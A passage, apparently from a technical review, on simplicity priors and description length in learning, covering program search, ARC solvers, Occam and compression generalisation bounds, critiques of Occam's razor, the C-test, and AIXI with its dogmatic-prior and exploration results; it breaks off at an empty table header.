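It is better to choose a time limit by calculating how much longer a program the search could find with more time. If each extra bit of program length doubles the search, extending the limit from ten minutes to a day allows programs about seven bits longer. Using a thousand computers adds another ten bits. Naming one operation in Silva's system takes almost six bits, so the longer time limit allows roughly one more operation. When such a search fails, changing the language or supplying more knowledge will usually help more than waiting.

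Reusing results from other sequences is another way to supply knowledge, but Silva ruled it out by starting each search with an empty library. Other systems for the same encyclopedia do reuse results. Silva cites LODA, which has found programs for roughly 150,000 sequences and lets those programs call one another, and a system by Gauthier and Urban that learns from the programs it has already found. If a program calls a library, its length no longer measures everything needed to generate the data. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants a solution, but a researcher who wants to certify a discovery has to count the library's length too or do without the library.

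### One puzzle at a time

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles designed to test learning from a few examples. Each puzzle shows several pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu (2025), describes CompressARC, a learner that replaces the search over programs with gradient descent. It trains a small network, with about 76,000 initially random weights, on a single puzzle and no other data.

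The network generates all the grids of the puzzle, including the missing answer. Training minimises an estimate of description length, which, as in a two-part code, is the number of bits needed to specify the network's input plus the number needed to correct its mistakes on the known grids. The missing grid adds nothing to this length, so the answer is whatever the network generates for that grid once it has a short description of the known ones. Liao and Gu also built the network so that, for example, it treats all colours alike until the puzzle's grids distinguish them. This is structure in the sense of the previous sections, since the learner doesn't have to discover it.

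CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles in the first version of the benchmark, in around 20 minutes each on a consumer graphics card. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *Claude Opus 5*, reports that this large language model scored 97.5% on a different set of puzzles from the same version. The benchmark is thus close to solved, but by models that learned from enormous amounts of other data. CompressARC's 20% is still interesting as a measure of what a learner can achieve through short descriptions alone, given only one puzzle and some well-chosen symmetries.

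### Letting a language model propose the hypotheses

A language model can also do the search, by suggesting a few plausible rules for a separate procedure to rank. In *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*, Barber, Young and colleagues (2025) tried this on Mini-ARC, a version of the corpus with five-by-five grids. They asked GPT-4 for possible rules in English, such as "objects propagate vertically up and down until blocked". They scored each rule by multiplying its simplicity by the fraction of cells it predicted correctly in the examples. Simplicity fell linearly from the shortest rule to the longest, measured in tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes. The researchers then chose each cell's colour by a vote among the rules.

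They compared this with Bayesian model averaging, which here weighted the same rules by fit alone.

| Test | Correct cells, simplicity and fit | Correct cells, fit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Columns shift alternately up and down, 6 rules | 16 of 25 | 12 of 25 |
| A shape moves to the centre, 6 rules | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Columns shift alternately up and down, 20 rules | 15 of 25 | 16 of 25 |

Barber and colleagues emphasise that their method was less overconfident when the rules were poor. Three grids are far too few to establish this, and the researchers themselves say that larger tests are needed. If a puzzle counts as solved only when every cell is right, both methods solved the same puzzle.

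The score also differs from Solomonoff's prior, which halves a rule's weight for every extra bit. Halving would make large differences in weight between rules of moderately different length, whereas the score falls in a straight line with length and makes only small ones. The longest rule, however, gets almost no weight, no matter how well it fits. In the test with 20 rules, the lowest-ranked rule got a weight of 0.008, while weighting by fit alone gave it 0.080. Adding one very long rule to the list would raise the simplicity of most of the others and bring their scores closer together, even though those rules were unchanged.

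Length in English is also a poor substitute for program length. "Objects replicated vertically in output grid" is short partly because it leaves out which objects, how often and how far. A program would have to specify all of this, which would make it longer. A more faithful version would prompt the language model for programs, run them on the examples, and add the bits needed to correct any remaining errors to each program's length, as a two-part code does.

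Barber and colleagues acknowledge that no scoring scheme can make up for a missing hypothesis, since ranking can only choose among the proposed rules. In the alternating-columns tests, none of the proposed rules captured the true one, and increasing their number from 6 to 20 mostly added variations on the same mistakes. The language model uses knowledge from its training to reduce the search from thousands of programs to a handful, but its user can't easily tell which hypotheses it has left out.

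## Checking whether a short hypothesis will hold on new examples

Finding a short program that fits the examples doesn't show how often it will be wrong on new ones. Silva held back part of each sequence as a test. One can also calculate a limit on the error from the length of a hypothesis and the number of examples it fits, without holding any back. Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth introduced this approach in *Occam's razor* (1987), building on Leslie Valiant's 1984 theory of learning. In Valiant's theory, a successful learner is probably approximately correct (PAC), which means that with probability at least 1 − δ its hypothesis is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases.

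### How many bad hypotheses can pass by luck

A hypothesis that is wrong on 5% of cases has a chance of 0.95^100, or 0.6%, of getting 100 independent examples right. In general, a hypothesis with an error above ε fits m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). One bad hypothesis is therefore unlikely to survive many examples, but a learner that considers a great many hypotheses gives luck a great many chances. There are at most 2^L hypotheses of L bits, so the probability that any bad one among them fits all the examples is at most 2^L·e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the Occam bound:

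ε = (L·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a 50-bit hypothesis that fits them all has an error of at most 3.8%, and a 200-bit hypothesis has an error of at most 14.2%. Each further bit adds 0.07 percentage points to this bound. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.000001 adds only 1.1 points.

The learner doesn't have to choose a hypothesis length in advance. If each hypothesis of L bits is allowed a risk of δ·2^−L, the total risk is at most δ by the Kraft inequality, and the formula holds for every length at once. The learner can therefore look at the data first and then pick any hypothesis that fits.

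The learner can't choose the code after seeing the labels, because a code designed to suit them can give any hypothesis a one-bit name. It can choose the best of 1,000 codes fixed beforehand if it adds the 10 bits that identify the code to the hypothesis's length, which raises the error bound from 3.8% to 4.5%. The new cases must also come from the same source as the training examples, independently of one another, so the bound doesn't cover a classifier trained on one person's handwriting and used on someone else's. This assumption lets the bound apply to the very next case, whereas the bounds for Solomonoff's prior limit only the total error over a sequence.

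If the hypothesis makes some errors in training, a standard version of the bound adds a margin to the training error:

error ≤ training error + √((L·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

For the earlier example of 100 labels, this gives a limit of 36% for the 30-bit rule and 28% for "all yes", although the two-part code made the rule about a hundred times as probable. The code lengths measure how well each hypothesis accounts for the data, while the bound covers the worst case for how much a hypothesis's fit is due to luck. That allowance is larger for a longer hypothesis because there are more hypotheses of that length, so one is more likely to fit by luck. If the error rates stay the same, the rule has the lower limit once there are about 430 labels.

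A test on held-out examples is often more informative than the Occam bound. Suppose the learner trains on 900 of its 1,000 examples and then gets the other 100 right. Its error is at most 3.0%, with the same confidence, however long its hypothesis is. The Occam bound on all 1,000 examples is lower than this only for hypotheses of 38 bits or less. With three examples, as in Schmidhuber's counting task, the Occam bound exceeds 100% for any hypothesis of one bit or more. The search still found the right weights in that task, so a bound above 100% is not evidence that a hypothesis is wrong.

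### Short enough to learn

Blumer and colleagues didn't require the shortest hypothesis. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, explain that the reason was computational. For some kinds of hypothesis, including finite automata, finding the shortest one that fits is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it in a reasonable time on every data set. An Occam algorithm is a polynomial-time learner that only has to find a consistent hypothesis of at most

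s^c · m^α bits,

where s is the length of the true hypothesis, c is a constant of at least 1, and α is below 1. The allowed length may grow with the number of examples, but more slowly than the number itself, so the bound on the error still falls towards zero.

The limit on error can fall very slowly as examples are added. Suppose the true hypothesis takes 50 bits, c is 1 and α is 1/2. After 1,000 examples, a learner that finds a 50-bit hypothesis has a limit of 3.8%. A learner that uses the full length allowed may return a hypothesis of 1,581 bits, which is too long for the limit to be useful. It needs a million examples to reach a limit of 3.5%, and by then its hypothesis is 50,000 bits long.

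*Sharpening Occam's Razor*, by Li, Tromp and Vitányi, reduces the number of examples needed by replacing the length of the hypothesis with its Kolmogorov complexity relative to the target, the true rule being learned. The proof only has to count the hypotheses that the algorithm might return for one particular target. The learner doesn't know the target, but someone analysing the algorithm can still consider how many bits it would take to describe the output given the target.

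One example is a rule that requires certain features to be present and others to be absent. Suppose there are 10,000 features and the true rule mentions 9,900 of them. The standard algorithm starts with every possible requirement and deletes those that a positive example contradicts. It never deletes a true requirement, so its output is the true rule plus some extra requirements about the other 100 features. The output may require each of these features to be present, require it to be absent, or not mention it. Specifying these 100 choices takes 100 × log₂ 3, or about 158 bits, while writing out the whole rule takes about 10,000.

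Li, Tromp and Vitányi also apply the bound to reconstructing a DNA sequence of three billion letters from fragments of 500 letters. A common method repeatedly merges the two fragments that overlap most. The result consists largely of stretches of the true sequence, so a few positions in that sequence are enough to describe each stretch. They calculate that this version of the bound requires about a seventh as many fragments as the version based on length. They assume that the merged sequence is at most twice as long as necessary, which is widely believed but unproven. This version helps estimate how many examples an algorithm will need, but it can't certify a particular hypothesis, because the learner would have to know the truth to measure the hypothesis's distance from it.

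The Occam bound shows that learners that compress will generalise. Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt proved a partial converse in 1990. To see its main idea, suppose a deterministic learner needs 1/ε examples to reach an error of ε, and someone has 10,000 labelled examples. They train the learner on 100 of these, drawn at random. With high probability, its hypothesis is wrong on at most 1% of the 10,000, so there are at most 100 exceptions. The 100 training examples and the exceptions together determine all 10,000 labels. If each example takes 20 bits to write down, this description takes at most 4,000 bits, compared with 10,000 to list the labels directly.

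The original converse, that a learnable class has an algorithm for finding short hypotheses that fit the data, requires a class that allows exceptions, so that a rule with a list of corrections still belongs to it. Li, Tromp and Vitányi offer an alternative for classes that allow three hypotheses to be combined by majority vote. They weight the first hypothesis's mistakes heavily enough that the second must get them all right, and they train the third only on the mistakes of the first two. At most one of the three is then wrong on any example, so the majority is right on all of them. Threshold circuits, a simple kind of neural network, meet the majority-vote condition but not the exceptions condition. Some reasonable classes meet neither. *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023) removes a further weakness of the original converse, in which the length of the hypothesis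 depended on the required confidence δ.

For these classes, learnability and compressibility are equivalent. But the proof that learnability implies compressibility turns any successful learner into a compressor, even one with no preference for short hypotheses, so it gives no evidence that short hypotheses are more often true.

### Settling for a nearly shortest description

In the Occam bound, returning a hypothesis ten bits longer than necessary costs 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 examples. In sequence prediction the learner chooses a hypothesis again at every step, and small failures to find the best one can accumulate. Poland and Hutter's bound for the shortest two-part code assumed that the learner always finds it. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression*, ask what happens if it doesn't. Their learner minimises

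λ·L(H) + L(D | H),

where λ sets how heavily the length of the hypothesis counts, but it may stop at any hypothesis whose score is close to the minimum.

If "close" means within a fixed number C of bits and λ is at least 1, the learner still converges. For a true source of K bits that is among the hypotheses, its expected total squared error is at most

336·λ·2^(C/λ)·2^K.

With λ = 1, a slack of ten bits multiplies the bound by 1,024. Raising λ to 5 reduces that factor to 5 × 2², or 20, so a heavier penalty on length compensates for an inexact search. Li, Teng and colleagues also construct cases that come within a constant factor of this bound, apart from small corrections.

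The guarantee no longer holds when λ is below 1. After 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the hypothesis "a fair coin" scores about 1,000 bits. A hypothesis that contains the whole record takes about 1,000 bits to state and leaves nothing to describe, so it scores about 900 at λ = 0.9, even though it can predict anything for the next toss. In the example of the 100 labels, the rule still scored best when lengths counted at a fifth of their proper value. But the learner had only three hypotheses to choose from there, whereas the set of all computable sources always includes one that memorises the data.

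A slack measured as a percentage is unsafe for every λ. Suppose the learner accepts any score within 1% of the best, and the source is again a fair coin. The hypothesis that heads has a 55% chance uses 1.007 bits per toss to describe the record, so once the record is long, the learner may keep that hypothesis forever. Its prediction is off by 0.05 on every toss, so the total error grows without limit. After a million tosses, 1% amounts to 10,000 bits, so the learner could miss a great deal of structure.

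These failures are worst cases. Some learner within the permitted slack fails, but a particular training method may do better. Even so, coming within 1% of the best compression guarantees nothing about how well a learner predicts.

### Compressing a language model

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* notes that a neural network stored with a fixed number of bits per parameter has a description length proportional to its number of parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, a network with a billion parameters takes 16 billion bits to describe. With this encoding, the Occam bound on its error falls below 100% only after 11 billion independent examples.

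The solution is to find a network that has a shorter description and behaves almost as well. If someone could compress the original network to 10 million bits, then with 100 million examples the compressed network's error would exceed its training error by at most 19 percentage points. This guarantee applies only to the compressed network. The compression method must be fixed in advance, or its description must count towards the total length.

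Lotfi and colleagues applied compression bounds to large language models in two 2024 papers. Ebtekar and colleagues list both papers among the evidence that small description length can explain why practical networks don't overfit. They also list several negative results, and consider the question unresolved after much investigation.

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) derives a network's description length from its training run. It uses the network's prequential regret, which is roughly the extra loss from having to predict each example before learning from it. The expected regret is an upper limit on the number of bits needed to describe the trained parameters, given the training algorithm. A network that learns quickly therefore has a short description in this sense, however many parameters it has.

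The PAC-MDL bound uses this length to limit how far the error on a test set can exceed the error on the training set. Here, a description is any string that, together with the unlabelled cases from both sets, determines all their labels. For the trained network to fit this definition, the description also has to specify which cases were used for training.

All these bounds concern new text from the same source as the training text, so they don't cover a user's question on a subject that the source hardly touches. Even for ordinary text, the assumption of independence is doubtful because the web contains many copies and near-copies. A low bound is good evidence against memorisation, but finding out how a model will do on a new kind of task still requires testing it on that task.

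### Few hypotheses or simple ones

Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani's textbook chapter *Occam's Razor* presents the Occam theorem as a formal justification of the razor, though in a restricted setting. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann disputes this in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020). The proof uses the length of hypotheses only to limit their number, so it would work equally well for any other set of the same size. Herrmann proves a parallel theorem for a learner that considers only the most complex hypotheses. That theorem would justify an "Anti-Occam's Razor" by the same reasoning.

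For example, suppose we list 1,000 programs, each a million bits long, before seeing the data. If one of them fits 1,000 examples, its error is at most 1.0%. Cosma Shalizi makes a similar argument in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, using programs whose serial numbers are prime. Their length doesn't matter because there are so few of them, and a random set of programs as sparse as the primes would work equally well. A defender of the razor could correctly answer that every program on such a list has a short name, its position, but then "short" means only that the program is on the list.

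Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that if each hypothesis can be written in endlessly many ways, no description is the longest, so there are no most complex hypotheses. They acknowledge that Herrmann's point still holds, since it requires only some set of hypotheses chosen for a reason other than simplicity.

Their better reply is that a bound on error is useless if no hypothesis in the set fits the data. An Occam algorithm's length limit is always at least the length of the true hypothesis, so its set always includes the true one. An arbitrary list of 1,000 long programs will include one that fits only if whoever chose them already knew something about the truth. Herrmann argues that the standard result also relies on an unstated assumption, that each set of hypotheses contains one similar enough to the target. Keinath-Esmail and Louis answer that only the rivals of an Occam algorithm need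 this assumption.

The two sides end up with similar positions. Keinath-Esmail and Louis agree that the theorem gives no reason to think a simpler hypothesis is more likely to be true, and they suspect that Blumer and colleagues' remarks about the razor were mostly decoration. But they defend sorting hypotheses by length as useful in practice. Length can't go below zero, so a learner that knows nothing about the target can start with the shortest hypotheses and raise the length limit until one fits. They concede that other ways of sorting could serve the same purpose.

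Sterkenburg seeks a different justification in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023). He defends a preference for simple classes of hypotheses rather than simple individual hypotheses, and only relative to the class a learner has chosen. The mathematics seems to support no more than this. The Occam bound supports trusting a short hypothesis that someone has found and checked against enough data, but it doesn't guarantee that a short one exists.

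### Choosing the weakest hypothesis

In *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, Michael Timothy Bennett (2023) rejects length as a criterion. In his framework, a hypothesis is a set of conditions, and its weakness is the size of its extension, the set of all statements in the language that include those conditions. Among the hypotheses that give exactly the right decisions on the known cases, Bennett chooses the weakest, on the principle that explanations "should be no more specific than necessary".

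Weakness and brevity can conflict. Bennett gives a small language with six complete statements and two hypotheses that fit the known cases. One hypothesis is the single condition z, which two of the six statements include. The other is the pair of conditions j and k, which is longer but weaker because four of the statements include it.

Bennett argues that if all tasks are equally likely, choosing the weakest hypothesis maximises the chance of being right about a larger task that contains the known one. The proof counts every set of further decisions that a hypothesis permits, and a weaker hypothesis permits more of them. This counting step looks doubtful, because by Bennett's own definition a hypothesis is right about a task only if it permits exactly the correct decisions. Once the situations in the larger task are fixed, each hypothesis matches only one set of correct decisions. If all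 such sets were equally likely, every hypothesis that fits the known cases would have the same chance of being right, as in the no-free-lunch theorems.

The experiments don't depend on the proof. Bennett used binary addition and multiplication with four bits of input and four bits of output, so each operation has 16 correct eight-bit strings. In each trial, a program removed one bit position from the strings, and the task was to restore it. The program saw between 4 and 14 complete strings and constructed two hypotheses in propositional logic, the weakest and the shortest. A hypothesis succeeded if it reproduced all 16 strings.

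| Operation | Strings seen | Success rate, weakest | Success rate, shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 11% | 10% |
| Addition | 10 | 27% | 13% |
| Addition | 14 | 68% | 24% |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% | 1% |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% | 8% |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% | 21% |

Bennett summarises this as between 1.1 and 5 times the success rate of the shortest hypothesis. The factor of 5 comes from comparing 5% with 1%, where a handful of trials makes the difference, and the factor of 1.1 is well within the margin of error. The rows with 14 strings are better evidence, with ratios of 2.8 and 2.2. (A later paper, *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), reports a "110-500% improvement", but a rate that is 110% of another is an improvement of only 10%.)

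The results show that the weakest formula can beat the shortest one in a particular logical language, but not that it would beat the shortest program. Propositional logic has no loops or variables for numbers, so it can't express "add the two inputs" as a general procedure, and a short formula in it may not correspond to anything people would call simple. Bennett also measures description length by counting the conditions in a hypothesis rather than bits on a reference machine. Two kinds of four-bit arithmetic are a narrow basis for a general claim, especially since changing the language can reverse a ranking by length. The 2025 paper adds that one can pursue weakness and simplicity together. A fair next test would compare the two criteria in a language with loops, on tasks that advocates of neither criterion had chosen.

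### Questions with only one short answer

A sequence puzzle is fair only if the terms shown determine what comes next. José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado generated the letter sequences for their 1998 C-test from programs in a minimal language and graded their difficulty by Levin complexity. They included a sequence only if it was "unquestionable", meaning that no program of comparable length fits the terms shown but continues differently.

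Hernández-Orallo illustrates this with two sequences. The sequence a, b, c, a is acceptable as an easy puzzle because every short program continues it with b. The sequence a, b, b, c, c is not acceptable, because "the nth letter n times" continues it with c, while "one a, then each letter twice" is about equally long and continues it with d. The earlier example of five programs would also fail, since its 8-bit and 9-bit programs give different next symbols. Adding terms usually solves the problem because it rules out competing programs or makes them longer.

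His 2026 revision, C-test ONE, replaces the minimal machine with a language model. A program is now a prompt in ordinary language, such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". Its length in bits is −log₂ of the probability the model assigns to the prompt given the sequence, and its running time is the number of tokens the model processes. If the model continues 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 correctly without a prompt, the program is zero bits long. This puts shared human knowledge into the reference machine, so the kings and queens of England count as a simple sequence even though no short calculation produces them.

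The revision also defines "comparable length". For any rule there is a rival that follows it up to the last term shown and then makes an exception. Hernández-Orallo therefore sets the tolerance at the length of the shortest exception clause, so that a rival counts only if it is shorter than the intended rule with an exception added. Every admitted sequence is therefore compressible. A program that merely lists the terms could continue in any way, so the best rule has to be shorter than the list by at least the tolerance.

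Hernández-Orallo gave the first set of questions to twelve language models. The models succeeded less often as Levin complexity rose (rank correlation −0.79), and their estimated abilities correlated at 0.76 with Epoch's Capabilities Index, a general measure of model performance. Models with 14 billion parameters could verify the questions, including some that none of the tested models could answer. The test could certify questions up to about 190 bits beyond the difficulty that GPT5Sol, the strongest model tested, could reach.

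A weak examiner can set questions for a stronger examinee because the examiner starts from the rule and only has to check it. Ruling out rival rules is harder. The original test enumerated short programs, but nobody can enumerate all the prompts of a given complexity, so the new test uses a language model to search for less complex ones. If that search misses a rival rule, the examinee may find it and lose the mark for a continuation that is as well supported as the official answer.

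## Using a simplicity prior in an agent that acts

Unlike a sequence predictor's predictions, an agent's actions can affect the data it sees next. The standard model divides time into cycles. In each cycle, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible. A hypothesis about the environment is a program that reads the agent's actions and prints observations and rewards. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every possible history.

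### AIXI

Marcus Hutter combined Solomonoff's prior with decision theory in 2000 and named the resulting agent AIXI. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, presents it as a mathematical definition of the problem of artificial intelligence for someone with unlimited computing power. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write the action it takes in cycle t as

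a_t = argmax_{a_t} Σ_{o_t r_t} ... max_{a_{t+m}} Σ_{o_{t+m} r_{t+m}} [r_t + ... + r_{t+m}] · Σ_q 2^−length(q).

Here a, o and r are actions, observations and rewards, and m is the number of cycles the agent looks ahead. The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

1. The last sum covers every program q that, given the actions up to cycle t+m, prints exactly the observations and rewards in question. These begin with what has already happened, so programs that contradict the past drop out. The sum is the weight of one possible future.
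2. The square bracket is the total reward in that future.
3. Each Σ over an observation and a reward averages over what the environment might return in that cycle.
4. Each max picks the best action given everything the agent will have seen by then. The argmax at the front returns the action to take now.

Suppose a machine has two buttons, and only two programs fit the history. Button A gives half a point per press under both programs. Button B gives nothing under the 10-bit program and a full point under the 11-bit program. The shorter program has twice the weight, so the agent assigns B a one-in-three chance of being the better button.

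| Presses left | Expected total, A throughout | Expected total, B first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.67 |

With three presses left, trying B first gets the agent 3 points if B gives a reward. If it doesn't, the agent returns to A and still gets 1 point. AIXI therefore tries B when it has enough time left to use what it learns, and it needs no separate rule for exploring.

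AIXI's expected reward, averaged over all computable environments weighted by the simplicity prior, is at least as high as any other agent's. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says AIXI is optimal in precisely this sense, but that other agents can do better in individual environments.

### Beliefs that no observation corrects

Suppose instead that, under the 10-bit program, the first press of B breaks the machine and neither button ever gives points again. Trying B is then worth an average of a third of a point per remaining press, compared with half a point for A, so AIXI always presses A, however many presses remain. Both programs predict half a point for A, so their weights stay at two to one. If the 11-bit program is the true one, the agent never learns this and earns half of what it could.

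Solomonoff's convergence theorem holds for an agent that acts, but only for the actions it takes. Veness and colleagues prove that, for any fixed sequence of actions, the total squared error of the predictions is at most K(μ)·ln 2, where μ is the true environment. The agent that presses A forever easily meets this bound because it predicts every reward correctly, but the theorem doesn't cover its belief about B.

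Hutter gives two examples to show that no agent could have a guarantee like the predictor's. In the first example, the agent's initial action leads either to heaven, with a reward of 1 in every later cycle, or to hell, with a reward of 0. Which action leads where depends on the environment, so every policy does as badly as possible in one of the two environments.

In the second case, only one of many actions ever gives a reward. A predictor learns the right answer after each mistake, but this agent learns only that the action it tried was wrong. If there are 2^20 actions, it may fail more than a million times, whereas a predictor makes at most 20 mistakes on a sequence with a 20-bit program.

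Hutter concluded that it was fairer to count wrong decisions than lost reward. He compared the agent's decision in each cycle with that of an agent that knows the environment and has the same history, so a fatal first choice counts as a single mistake. He claimed that AIXI's fraction of wrong decisions would go to zero in every relevant environment, though he allowed for strange exceptions. Laurent Orseau later proved that AIXI does not become asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. In the example with the breakable machine, the agent makes the wrong decision in every cycle.

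### A machine that makes the agent obey

The breakable machine example required only a slightly unlucky prior. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) go further. For any computable policy π, they construct a prior under which AIXI follows π. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a policy's value is a weighted average of its expected rewards.

The construction starts from an ordinary universal mixture ξ and adds an environment ν. As long as the agent follows π, ν behaves exactly as ξ predicts. After any other action, ν returns a reward of 0 forever. The new mixture is

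ξ' = ½·ν + (ε/2)·ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make the same predictions, so no observation can shift weight from one to the other. At ε = 0.01, ν keeps 99% of the weight. A different action earns nothing under ν, and at most 1 under the remaining 1%, so its value is less than 0.01. The agent will therefore follow π as long as it expects π to earn more than 0.01. Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior, because the fear of hell makes the agent conform to an arbitrary ideology.

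For example, suppose the agent predicts bits and gets a reward of 1 for each correct one. If π gets every third bit right, AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior will also get only a third right, which is worse than flipping a coin. The threat has no effect on an agent that looks only one cycle ahead, because such an agent ignores later punishment.

This differs from the machine dependence of prediction because a small change to the machine can do unlimited damage. At ε = 0.01, running the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one takes only about seven extra bits. Switching to a machine with a seven-bit translator adds at most seven bits to a predictor's total loss, but it can determine every action AIXI ever takes. The translator in the other direction has to describe π, but it is also short if π is a simple policy such as "do nothing". Leike and Hutter point out that if we exclude bad machines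 by requiring short translators to and from a trusted machine, someone must still choose the trusted machine, and the limit on translator length would have to be very strict to rule out simple policies.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* extends the result to collections of environments that don't include their own mixture. It pairs each environment with a copy that penalizes the agent for departing from a prescribed policy, and gives the copy far more weight than the original.

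A second construction makes AIXI indifferent between all actions. For an agent with two actions and a lifetime of m cycles, the new machine uses the first m bits of each program to determine which of the agent's actions to swap before the environment receives them. All patterns of swaps are equally likely, so every sequence of actions has the same expected reward. This machine is less natural than the dogmatic one because it has no programs of m bits or fewer and because a longer lifetime requires a different machine.

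### What happens to the claims of optimality

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the test uses the same reference machine as the agent. But Leike and Hutter show that AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the test uses a different machine. They also show that any computable policy, even doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the test's machine is chosen to suit it.

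AIXI is also Pareto optimal under any universal prior, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal. For any policy and any rival, some computable environment rewards the policy's choice forever and punishes the rival's at the first point where they choose differently. The rival therefore can't do at least as well in every environment.

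The statement in *From AGI to ASI* remains true, but it means only that AIXI maximises expected reward according to its own prior. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which seems right. This puts AIXI in a much weaker position than Solomonoff's predictor, which eventually corrects for a poor choice of machine by learning from its errors. An agent can do something similar if every mistake is recoverable. In environments with a finite number of states, all of which remain reachable, an agent that plans far enough ahead converges to the best policy, whatever its prior.

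### Making the agent explore

The proposed remedies make the agent explore more than is optimal under the prior. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) compares them by two standards. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap between its value and the best achievable value goes to zero with probability 1. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the gap's average over time go to zero. Both standards measure the best value achievable from the agent's current position, so an agent in an inescapable trap counts as optimal.

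Random exploration isn't enough. Suppose an agent explores with probability 1/t in cycle t, and an opportunity appears only in cycles 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The probabilities of exploring in those cycles add up to 1, so on average the agent explores the opportunity only once in an infinite lifetime. Exploring more often doesn't help in general, because the opportunity can be even rarer.

More successful agents explore according to what they might learn. Information gain measures how much an observation changes the agent's weights on its hypotheses. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents Inq, an agent that considers expeditions of every length, each planned to yield as much information as possible. Inq takes the next step of an expedition with a probability proportional to the expected gain, up to a limit of 1/2 for one-step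 expeditions and 1/1,100 for ten-step ones. Because the prior contains a finite amount of uncertainty, Inq can learn only a finite amount, and its exploration gradually dies out.

| Agent | How it explores | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | Draws a hypothesis at random according to its current weight and acts for a while as if it were true | Weak asymptotic optimality |
| BayesExp | Explores in bursts when the expected information gain exceeds a falling threshold | Weak asymptotic optimality |
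| Inq | Explores at random, more often when there is more to learn | Strong asymptotic optimality, if the agent doesn't become ever more farsighted |
| Mentee | Lets a mentor choose the action, more often when there is more to learn | Eventually does at least as well as the mentor |

Leike and Hutter had listed strong asymptotic optimality as impossible, relying on a proof that covers only deterministic policies. The proof does not apply to the agent Inq, because Inq explores at random. Its probability of exploring tends to zero, but it never stops exploring altogether.

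These guarantees don't depend on the reference machine, but agents that meet them can do very badly. On the two-button machine, any of the first three agents will eventually press B. If the 10-bit program is true, this breaks the machine, and the agent then gets zero reward but still counts as "optimal". Leike and Hutter already noted that BayesExp must take actions that it believes are very likely to be disastrous.

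Cohen and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They assume that no sequence of actions brings almost maximal reward forever, since an agent with such a sequence available could stop exploring. For an asymptotically optimal agent, every conceivable event then either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. The agent therefore ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", their term for being unable to bring about its own destruction. This happens because the agent must keep trying everything. If each attempt at something dangerous has a 1% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is about 0.7%.

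Mentee avoids this by leaving exploration to a mentor who may already know what is dangerous, and it needs the mentor less and less as it learns. But it is only guaranteed to do as well as the mentor. If the mentor never presses B, Mentee may never learn what B does. Matching the mentor still seems a better goal than asymptotic optimality when some mistakes are irreversible.

### AIXItl

AIXI is incomputable, so Hutter also defined AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits and runs each for at most t steps per cycle. These programs are candidate policies rather than models of the environment. Each outputs an action and an estimate of the reward the program will achieve, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. AIXItl would always choose a program that printed inflated estimates, so it admits only programs that it can prove never overestimate their reward.

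Hutter claims that AIXItl is at least as intelligent as any other agent within the same limits on length l and time t, by an order of intelligence that relies on such provable estimates. AIXItl takes on the order of t·2^l computing time per cycle. With l = 50, that is about 10^15 times as long as a single candidate takes. Universal search has the same exponential factor in its running time, but in AIXItl the factor applies to every cycle.

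### Monte Carlo AIXI

Veness and colleagues built the first practical approximation of AIXI by replacing the two parts that require too much computation. They replaced the sum over all programs with a mixture of prediction suffix trees. Each tree predicts the next bit from the most recent bits of the history, and can use more bits in some situations than in others. Context-tree weighting averages over all trees up to a maximum depth, giving smaller trees more weight, without evaluating each one separately.

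Planning also takes a lot of computation. Noughts and crosses has 9 actions and 19,683 possible observations, so looking nine cycles ahead would mean comparing about 10^47 futures. The agent instead samples a few hundred or thousand futures from its model and concentrates on the more promising branches, a method called Monte Carlo tree search.

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small problems without telling it the rules. The table shows how much experience and computing time the agent needed to play near-optimally on a workstation with eight processor cores.

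| Problem | Cycles of experience | Seconds per decision | Average reward per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
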